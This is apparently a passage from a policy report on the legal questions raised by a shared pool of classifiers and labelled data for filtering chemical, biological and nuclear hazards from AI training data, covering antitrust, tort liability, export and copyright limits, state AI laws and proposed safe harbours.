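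A promise to reach a minimum recall on a common test would be easier to defend than a promise to use a particular classifier, because developers could still compete to meet the standard while removing less harmless text. But it would still be an agreement about the product. A common threshold would be harder to justify, since it would come close to fixing how much biology every developer could teach its models.

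An agreement can also raise antitrust problems if it delays safety improvements. In 1969, the US government sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association over pollution-control devices. The companies had agreed to share their patents on these devices without charging royalties. The government alleged that they had also agreed not to compete in developing and installing the devices, and that this delayed cleaner cars. The companies settled the case that year without admitting wrongdoing.

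A filter pool could have the same problem if its members agreed, formally or not, that nobody would filter more thoroughly than the shared filter. Each company would avoid the cost of improving its safeguards, and none would look bad by comparison. A sound agreement would therefore leave members free to remove more or less data than the pool recommends.

The simplest way to make filtering compulsory is to pass a law. If Congress required developers to filter certain material, each company would be following a law rather than an agreement with its competitors. A government could also make filtering a condition of its contracts. The companies could lobby for such a rule together, because US law generally protects joint efforts to persuade the government, even when the resulting law would reduce competition.

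### Keeping competitors out

A pool that only some developers can join may put the others at a disadvantage. The Supreme Court ruled on a similar arrangement in 1945. The Associated Press, a news agency owned by newspapers, had rules that let its members make it very hard for local competitors to join. The court held that the rules broke the Sherman Act, even though the excluded newspapers could get news elsewhere.

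Later decisions have been more lenient. In 1985, the court considered a group of office-supply shops that bought goods together and had expelled a member. It held that expulsion isn't automatically illegal unless the group has market power or controls something that competitors need. By this standard, a filter pool has little power to keep anyone out of the market today, because a developer can release a model without a hazard filter, and many probably do.

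That could change quickly if filtering became a condition of doing business. If the proposed Standards Authority certified only models whose developers had used the pool's classifier, and large customers bought only certified models, a developer without access to the classifier could lose much of its market. Open-weight developers would have an especially strong complaint if companies that keep their weights private had written the rules.

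Manipulating a safety standard can be illegal even when the standard is reasonable. In the late 1970s, a new plastic pipe for electrical wiring threatened steel pipe sales. Steel producers packed a meeting of a private fire-safety association with new members to vote against approving the plastic version. Many local governments adopted the association's code, so the vote kept the product out of much of the market. In 1988, the Supreme Court refused to treat packing the meeting as protected lobbying. AI companies could abuse a vote on which filters count as safe in the same way.

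A pool has good reasons to turn some applicants away. A developer with poor security might leak the labelled data, and export controls might forbid sending some of it to a Chinese company. These reasons are much more convincing if the pool applies the same written rules to everyone. If it rejects a small company for lacking a security team but lets a large member keep the data on an unprotected server, a court might doubt that security was the real reason.

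Antitrust law also gives companies a reason not to share their filters. A single company usually has no duty to share its technology with competitors, so OpenAI takes almost no antitrust risk by keeping its filter private. The risk arises if it shares the filter with some competitors and they jointly refuse to share it with others. A cautious lawyer might therefore recommend not sharing the filter at all, which is the worst outcome for small developers.

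### The dispute over slowing down

The 2026 dispute began on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for coordinated limits on how fast companies improve their models. Amodei acknowledged the antitrust problem and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support that day. Altman later said OpenAI didn't think it had to wait for an exemption before starting work.

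Four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued on 18 September in *Buist v. Anthropic*. They allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google broke section 1 by agreeing to improve their models more slowly. Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, explains that the plaintiffs say they are paying the same price for a product that will improve less than it would have under competition. They want triple damages for themselves and other subscribers, and a court order to end the alleged agreement.

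The plaintiffs' evidence is unusual because it comes almost entirely from public statements and news reports, with no leaked emails or secret witnesses. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they also treat the request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew their plan was legally risky. The plaintiffs don't claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake. Under *Professional Engineers*, even a sincere concern for safety wouldn't excuse an agreement whose main effect was to suppress competition.

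The plaintiffs still have a lot to prove. Several executives publicly agreeing with an essay may not amount to an agreement between their companies, but the plaintiffs also allege that company representatives had been meeting regularly since July. Levine notes that the plaintiffs concede that any slowdown hasn't yet affected the products on sale. As of early October, the companies hadn't responded to the complaint. Their responses were due in mid-October, and the court scheduled the first case conference for 23 December. There appear to be no public reports of a ruling by early December.

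Whatever happens to the case, its central theory does not fit a voluntary filter pool well. The alleged agreement would limit how quickly each company improves its whole product. A developer that borrows a filter can still improve its models at its own pace, because screening the data adds less than 1% to the computing required. The theory would fit much better if members promised not to release any model until its training data had passed through the shared filter, since a delay in updating the filter would then delay every member's products.

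The case could still discourage sharing, because a company might hesitate to ask the government about a filter pool if a request for legal permission can become evidence of guilt. This fear seems somewhat exaggerated. Huamani reports that the plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking for an exemption, and Stan's account suggests that they object to the companies going ahead without one. A company that described a filter pool to the government and waited for an answer would be in a much better position.

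### Little support for an exemption

The administration was suspicious of the companies' request. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, who said he was giving his personal opinion, noted that companies were asking for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He described the regulations as "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that the companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators, and described the exemption they wanted as broad. Amodei had publicly asked for a narrow one.

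Congress doesn't look much more receptive. Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. Critics of the industry's market power were hostile too. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request "a ruse", but also proposed a way to structure safety talks between the companies.

Ferguson's objection applies to some versions of a filter pool. If the largest companies persuaded the government to require filtering and then controlled the only good filter, they would create the kind of barrier he describes. A pool that gave small developers a free classifier would lower a barrier to entry, so the same concern about competition would count in its favour.

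Many antitrust specialists think AI companies don't need an exemption. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law gives the companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its panel how the law should treat an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities. In most of the published answers, panelists opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies.

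The panel's reasons varied. One expert pointed to a long history of industries using safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another worried that Congress would write a rule that quickly became outdated. That expert also warned against asking agencies to weigh safety against lost competition, because this is beyond their remit and expertise and *Professional Engineers* arguably rules it out. At least one was open to an exemption for explicit coordination. These are a few anonymous opinions collected by a lobby group, so they don't show what most antitrust lawyers think. But the panel was considering a much riskier agreement than a filter pool, and most still thought ordinary law could handle it.

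### What protection companies can get now

For more than two decades, companies planning to work with competitors could consult guidelines that the Justice Department and the FTC issued in 2000. In them, the agencies explained how they would analyse a joint project and said they would rarely challenge joint research if at least three other independent groups could do similar work. A pool that included every large AI developer might not have met that condition, but that alone wouldn't have made it illegal.

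The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. Ferguson, then an ordinary FTC commissioner, voted against the withdrawal. By July 2026, the agencies were working on a replacement, and the Chamber's experts were asking them to restore clear safe harbours, meaning conditions under which companies can expect no challenge from the agencies. There appear to be no public reports of a final version since then.

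This uncertainty may already have limited safety work. Some news reports in 2026 suggested that antitrust concerns had restricted what the Frontier Model Forum's members told one another about rivals copying their models. The reports are hard to check because the Forum is secretive, but they fit its executive director's request this year for clearer antitrust guidance on sharing. But information about model copying is more commercially sensitive than a hazard filter, since companies could use it to act together against a competitor.

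Companies can reduce the antitrust risk without waiting for new guidelines. The table shows the main ways to do so, from easiest to hardest to get.

| Route | What the companies get | What risk remains |
|---|---|---|
| Notice under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Rule-of-reason treatment and no triple damages for joint research | They can still lose a case and pay for the actual harm |
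| Justice Department business review letter or FTC advisory opinion | A statement of how the agency views a specific plan | The agency can change its mind, and private plaintiffs can still sue |
| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | A legal defence for actions within a plan that the government approves | The president's administration has to sponsor it |
| New exemption from Congress | Whatever protection Congress decides to give | Strong political opposition |

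The National Cooperative Research and Production Act is probably the best starting point. Congress passed the first version in 1984 because it feared that antitrust law was discouraging joint research. If the members of a project notify both agencies within 90 days of signing their agreement, a successful plaintiff can generally recover only its actual losses. In the earlier example, the most the small developer could owe would fall from $30 million to $10 million, plus interest and legal costs. The members don't need anyone's permission, but the government publishes their names and the purpose of the project.

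Labelling documents and developing a classifier could plausibly count as joint research, since the act covers experiments, testing and the exchange of research information. But it generally doesn't cover exchanges of information about prices or marketing that the research doesn't require, or restrictions on members' research outside the project. A rule against developing a competing filter would therefore probably fall outside the act. A rule forcing every member to use the shared filter in its products might also fall outside it.

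A business review letter would address the pool more directly. The members would describe their plan to the Justice Department, which would say whether it currently intended to challenge the plan. The letter wouldn't bind a court or stop customers from suing, but it would reassure cautious lawyers and show smaller companies which terms the department considered acceptable. One of the Chamber's experts stressed that the agencies would have to reply promptly. Another thought such a letter would suit AI safety well but doubted that today's agencies would handle it well.

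The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. It allows the government to sponsor agreements between competitors that help national defence, and gives the companies a legal defence if someone sues them for carrying out those agreements. The government used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. Keeping weapons knowledge out of AI models might qualify as national defence. But the attorney general would first have to find that a less anticompetitive agreement couldn't achieve the same purpose, and an ordinary voluntary pool might well achieve it.

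### The position in Europe

The EU's rules lead to similar conclusions. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition. It exempts agreements that bring enough technical or economic benefit, give consumers a fair share of it, and restrict competition no more than necessary. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking these rules.

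In 2021, the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the agreement. The Commission did not object to some of their other technical cooperation, such as designing a common filler neck for the exhaust-cleaning fluid. Sharing a filter looks more like designing the filler neck, but agreeing on how much each company will filter looks more like the illegal agreement.

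The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors also help a pool. Under them, a standard is normally lawful if anyone affected can take part in setting it, the process is transparent, nobody has to follow the standard, and companies can get access to it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. The guidelines are clearer on this point than anything the US agencies currently have in force, and a pool designed to satisfy them would also avoid most of the US antitrust risks.

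### Terms that would lower the risk

The agreement should be narrow. It could cover labelled CBRN documents, the classifiers trained on them and reports of errors, and it could forbid any discussion of prices, customers, release dates or future models. The Forum's members already limit what they may do with the safety information they exchange. A pool should also keep its meetings and staff separate from any talks about slowing AI development, so that a court examining those talks wouldn't find that they also covered the filter.

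Members should be free to use the filter, change its threshold, build their own or use none. The pool can publish test results and recommend a setting, but it shouldn't punish a member for choosing another. Any developer that meets written security rules should be able to join, whether or not it releases its weights. Fees should reflect the cost of providing the service and the developer's size. The pool should give rejected applicants its reasons and let them appeal to someone who doesn't work for a competitor.

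An independent custodian would make these promises easier to believe. It could check applicants' security and keep their training data private without giving any member a say in decisions about its competitors. But it would have to be independent in practice. If the largest companies appointed its board and could withdraw its funding, a court might treat the custodian's decisions as theirs.

These terms have a safety drawback, because a voluntary pool can't make a careless developer filter its data. The other companies would risk violating antitrust law if they agreed to pressure that developer or refuse to do business with it. So a government would have to require filtering by law.

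## Who answers for it if a shared filter fails or leaks?

If a model trained with a shared filter helped someone hurt people, the developer that released the model would be the easiest party to sue. The custodian would be harder to sue, and whoever supplied the labels harder still. Any of these claims could fail, because the injured person would have to prove that the filter's mistake changed what the attacker could do. A leak of labelled data would be simpler to sue over, at least for the pool's members, who would have contracts with whoever lost the data.

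No court appears to have ruled on a pretraining filter. In an appendix on biological risks, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues explain that the US has no special AI liability statute, so judges would apply ordinary state tort law, the law on compensation for harm. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused real harm. The details vary between states, so the same facts could lead to different results.

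### Forty missed papers

Suppose a small company screens its training data with the pool's classifier, at the recommended threshold, and releases an open-weight model. The classifier misses forty papers on one method of making a toxin because nobody had labelled an example of that method. A year later, someone makes the toxin with the model's help and injures 30 people. One of the injured sues the developer, the laboratory that supplied the pool's toxin labels, and the custodian.

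A court would probably find that the developer owed the public reasonable care because it chose to release the model. The parties would then dispute what a careful developer would have done. Using a respected filter is good evidence of care. That evidence is weaker if the developer never read a sample of the filter's results or tested the finished model, and it may count for little if the developer ignored a warning about the filter's gap.

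Causation would be harder to prove. The claimant must show that, more likely than not, the injury would not have happened if the filter had worked. Suppose the attacker had an 80% chance of succeeding with the model as released and would have had a 50% chance with a properly filtered one. The papers the filter missed would then account for 30 of every 80 successes, or 38%, which is too low to prove causation. If the properly filtered model would have given him only a 20% chance, the missed papers would account for 75% of successes, and the claimant could win.

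Nobody could estimate those chances precisely. The developer could argue, citing research on filtering, that an attacker who had the forty papers could have pasted them into the prompt or fine-tuned a filtered model on them for less than $100. The claimant would reply that the actual attacker didn't have the papers and wouldn't have known which ones to look for. The cleanest test would be to retrain the model without the papers, but few injured people could afford that.

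The defendants would also argue that the attacker alone was to blame. Courts often reject this argument when the crime is the danger that a precaution was meant to prevent, and a hazard filter is meant to hinder people who want weapons. But in *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), a federal appeals court rejected claims against a company accused of making the fertiliser used in the Oklahoma City bombing, because it thought the company couldn't have foreseen the crime. A developer that had filtered its data to stop weapon-makers would find it harder to argue that such a crime was unforeseeable.

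The laboratory that supplied the labels has the best defence. Its labels were correct, and it never promised to cover every technique. Even if some labels had been wrong, it might still avoid liability, because courts are reluctant to hold people liable for mistakes in published information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom guide, and a federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher responsible. The court contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which earlier decisions had treated as products, and suggested that faulty software might be more like a chart. By that reasoning, supplying a classifier would be riskier than supplying labels.

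The claim against the custodian would depend on whether others relied on its work. In many states, someone who takes on a job that protects other people, even unpaid, can owe them reasonable care if others rely on the job being done properly. If the developer skipped its own tests because the custodian had advertised 95% recall, the claimant could argue that the custodian's figure left the public less safe. In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), New Jersey's highest court held that an association that set blood bank standards owed a duty to a patient who caught HIV from a transfusion. Other courts have been less willing to hold standard-setters responsible.

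A custodian could reduce this risk by publishing the languages, subjects and dates its tests covered, and by promptly warning every user about any gap. Its legal position would be weakest if it had known about the toxin papers and not warned users. If the custodian were a US government institute, the claim might fail because the government keeps its immunity from lawsuits over many policy decisions.

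### If care were no defence

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues describe two ways a new law could change who wins in court. One would follow SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have presumed a developer careless if it skipped required testing or couldn't show that it followed the industry's best practices, but the developer could have tried to prove otherwise.

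The other option is strict liability, under which the defendant pays even if it was careful. Its supporters compare AI models to wild animals, and classifiers and filters to their cages. The owner of a wild animal is liable for the harm it does, however well it was caged.

A negligence rule would reward a small developer for using a good shared filter, even if the filter failed. Under strict liability, the filter would help the developer only if it prevented the harm, so the developer would have more reason to look for gaps and less reason to adopt a filter just because it was respected. But a company that couldn't afford a large judgment might stop releasing models, or release them anyway and go bankrupt if sued.

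Sherwood-Randall and colleagues don't think lawsuits should be the main way to prevent biological attacks, and prefer testing and access rules that apply beforehand. They would put the legal duty on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply, which in their analysis means the developers of biological design tools. Under the same test, the custodian of a filter pool would be responsible for gaps in the labels, because it can fill them more cheaply than each user can, and each developer would be responsible for testing its own model, because it is best placed to do so.

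### A leak of the labelled data

In a second invented case, the custodian gives labelled data to five developers, and an employee at one of them copies it to an unprotected server. Within a week the data is on public websites.

The pool's members could sue the careless developer for breach of contract. They wouldn't need to wait for an attack, because they would already have lost a secret they had paid for. They could prove the cost of replacing it fairly easily, but would find it much harder to put a price on the weakened protection of every open-weight model already trained with the filter.

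Someone injured in a later attack would have no contract to rely on and would again have to prove causation. The attacker might have used the leaked papers to restore a model's knowledge, or found the same papers in a library. The attack could also come years after the leak, and the developer might no longer exist by then.

Liability would also depend on whether anyone could trace the leak. If all five developers held identical copies and nobody knew whose copy had leaked, the claimant might be unable to prove a case against any of them. Giving each developer a slightly different version would therefore help in court as well as in the investigation. If the custodian kept the only copy, there would be less doubt about the source, but the custodian would face most of the claims.

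### The filter as a standard of care

Courts judge whether a company took reasonable care partly by what others in the same business do. If most developers used the pool's filter, a company that used it properly could point to common practice, and one that didn't use it would have to explain why. Having a better filter of its own or training a model only on music could be a good reason, but saving a few thousand chip-hours would be a poor one.

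Developers could be held liable for not using a shared filter even if few others used it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost the barges they were towing in a storm. They had no working radios to receive weather warnings, and few tugs carried them. The appeals court still held the owner responsible, because radios were cheap and an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. The same reasoning could apply to an affordable shared filter, especially if it were easy to get. A developer that had been refused access to the filter would have a much better excuse for not using it.

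The same case limits the protection for users, because a court could find that everyone who relied on a filter with a known weakness in Russian had been careless. A standard of care also tends to reward doing what others do, so a developer that tried token filtering instead might reduce the danger further but find its choice harder to defend if something went wrong.

Contributors have a different worry, which is that their labels could be used against them. Suppose a large company adds a label to the pool in March marking a paper as hazardous, then trains its own model on that paper in June because it set a high threshold for filtering papers out. The label would be strong evidence that the company knew about the danger, and a court could order the custodian to hand over its records of who supplied each label.

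Refusing to contribute wouldn't fully protect the company, since its internal documents might show the same knowledge. US evidence rules generally stop a claimant from using improvements made after an injury to prove carelessness. Adding labels after an attack should therefore be fairly safe, but this protection doesn't cover labels written before the attack.

Claimants might also pursue a wealthy contributor because the small developer couldn't pay. This gives large companies a financial reason to stay out of a pool, even if they would probably defeat the claims. The Frontier Model Forum argues more generally that sharing safety information becomes less valuable if participants fear legal liability.

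Contracts can deal with part of the problem. The custodian could disclaim any promise that the filter catches everything, and developers could agree to cover claims against contributors. But someone injured by a toxin would not have signed the contract and could still sue. A small developer's promise to pay a contributor's legal bills is worth little if the developer is bankrupt. Insurance could cover some of the remaining risk, but liability policies often exclude nuclear harm and may exclude harm from other mass-casualty weapons, which are the risks the filter is meant to reduce.

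### Limits on handling the material

A pool could break the law by sharing its data, even if nobody were hurt. US export rules generally leave out information that is already published, so a public virology paper can usually be sent abroad without a licence. But an expert's unpublished notes on why the paper's method works could be controlled technical data. Sending them to a server in Geneva or showing them to a foreign employee in California could then require a licence.

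Even outside the special rule for nuclear weapon designs, a government's labels for public papers could themselves be classified. Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order on classification, allowed officials to classify a collection of individually unclassified items if the combination revealed something new and sensitive. A government's list of which public papers describe working methods could fit that description. A private company's own list generally wouldn't, unless the government had helped produce it or controlled it.

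Copyright is a more ordinary obstacle. Most scientific papers belong to publishers, and journal subscription terms often forbid bulk copying or sharing copies. US courts may allow some copying as fair use, but how a company got its copies can matter. In a 2025 case against Anthropic, a federal judge found that training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated ones wasn't.

Members of the pool could share only labels and references, and each developer could fetch the papers under its own licence. This would avoid most copying, but a leak of the list would still help attackers. Training the classifier on the custodian's computers would be safer, but the custodian would still need the right to use the papers.

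### Would the 2015 cyber security law help?

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects American companies that exchange information about cyber threats. Congress extended it only to 30 September 2026, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. A stopgap then kept the protections in force while banks and utilities asked for an extension through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). In early December 2026, the law was due to expire on 11 December unless Congress acted. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insisted that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*).

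The Act protects "cyber threat indicators", such as the details of a software flaw, and "defensive measures" against cyber threats. If companies share either one properly, courts must dismiss lawsuits over the sharing, under the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024). The Act also exempts the material from public records requests and preserves legal privileges, according to Inside Privacy.

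The Act almost certainly wouldn't cover a CBRN filter. Such a filter partly resembles a defensive measure, since it is a technique that a company applies to information stored on its computers, but a defensive measure must also address a cyber threat or security weakness. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) describe such a threat as something that could harm the security of a computer system or the information on it. A paper about a toxin threatens people but doesn't harm the computer that stores it.

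It could still cover some of the pool's other work. If hackers attacked the custodian, the custodian could share details of the attack with its members. A tool for finding text planted to corrupt a model would also be a better fit, because planted text damages the data itself. According to the text on GovInfo, the government's site for official documents, the sharing must be for a cybersecurity purpose and consistent with the protection of classified information.

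Congress could model a filter law on the Act, but the Act creates no duty to warn anyone or act after receiving a threat indicator, which would transfer badly to filters. A developer that learns its filter misses toxin papers should have to deal with the gap before its next training run. Under another provision, the Act itself doesn't make companies liable for choosing not to take part. A similar rule would suit a voluntary pool, though a court might still decide that a careful developer would have used the filter.

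### What the state AI laws require

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on the most powerful models, but none requires pretraining filters or protects a developer because it used a shared one. The table sets out their main duties. The Illinois reporting deadline comes from an earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The audit rule and penalties come from the law firm Latham & Watkins, which described the law as signed.

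| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
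| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |

The laws could still make a shared filter more important. SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to publish a safety framework and explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices". If using the pool's filter became such a practice, developers would have to address it. A company that promised in its framework to use the filter and then didn't could face a penalty. From 2028, an auditor in Illinois could check whether the company had kept its promise.

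The laws also forbid false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. This exception would probably cover a developer that repeated the custodian's recall figure, unless the developer had reason to doubt it.

Only the state attorneys general can seek these penalties, but the laws leave other legal claims intact, so the person injured by the toxin could still sue under ordinary tort law. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, would also leave a large developer free to argue that someone else was responsible, possibly the custodian or a contributor.

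These laws apply only from 10^26 training operations, about 5,000 times as many as a *Deep Ignorance* model took, so most small developers fall outside them. The main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form elsewhere. If a model only repeated one of the forty papers, the incident might not count, but it might if the model helped someone combine the papers into a working plan.

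The laws would also not cover many leaks from a pool. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights is a critical safety incident under these laws if it leads to death or injury. But a hazard classifier is far too small to be a frontier model, and labelled data has no weights. The pool's contracts would therefore have to require prompt notice of a leak.

### Should the law offer a safe harbour?

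Contributors have the strongest case for a safe harbour from liability, because they would earn little from sharing their labels but could spend years defending a lawsuit. A non-profit custodian could run out of money paying legal fees even if it won its case. There appear to be no public examples of a company withholding a filter for fear of being sued, but companies rarely announce such decisions.

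A safe harbour could also protect careless work. A custodian might stop looking for gaps once it had met the legal minimum, and people injured as a result would have nobody to sue. The Illinois General Assembly's proposed *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), for example, would shield a developer from liability even for a weapons attack that killed 100 people, unless the developer had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. In return, the developer would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report on the model's risks.

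OpenAI supported SB 3444, according to *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026). Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill set a "very low" bar and was unlikely to pass, while Anthropic backed a rival bill with incident reporting and liability for certain harms to children. SB 3444 would also do little for a filter pool because it covers only developers of very large or expensive models. It would exclude the small developer in the first case, the custodian and the laboratory.

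A better safe harbour would treat the participants differently. It could protect contributors from claims over honest mistakes in their labels, but not over labels they knew were false. The custodian could get similar protection if it met security rules, let outsiders test the filter and warned users quickly about gaps. Developers need less protection, because they decide what to release. At most, a developer that used the filter and tested the finished model could be presumed careful unless a claimant proved otherwise.

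Sherwood-Randall and colleagues would offer safe harbours only alongside binding safety requirements, as a reward for measures such as independent audits and thorough testing. That would address much of the concern about careless work, but injured people would still need compensation. A possible model is the US Price-Anderson Act, which since 1957 has limited nuclear power companies' liability for accidents while requiring them to carry insurance. The companies now also contribute to a shared fund if an accident costs more than one company's insurance covers. Large AI developers could pay into a similar fund in return for protection when they contribute labels to the pool.
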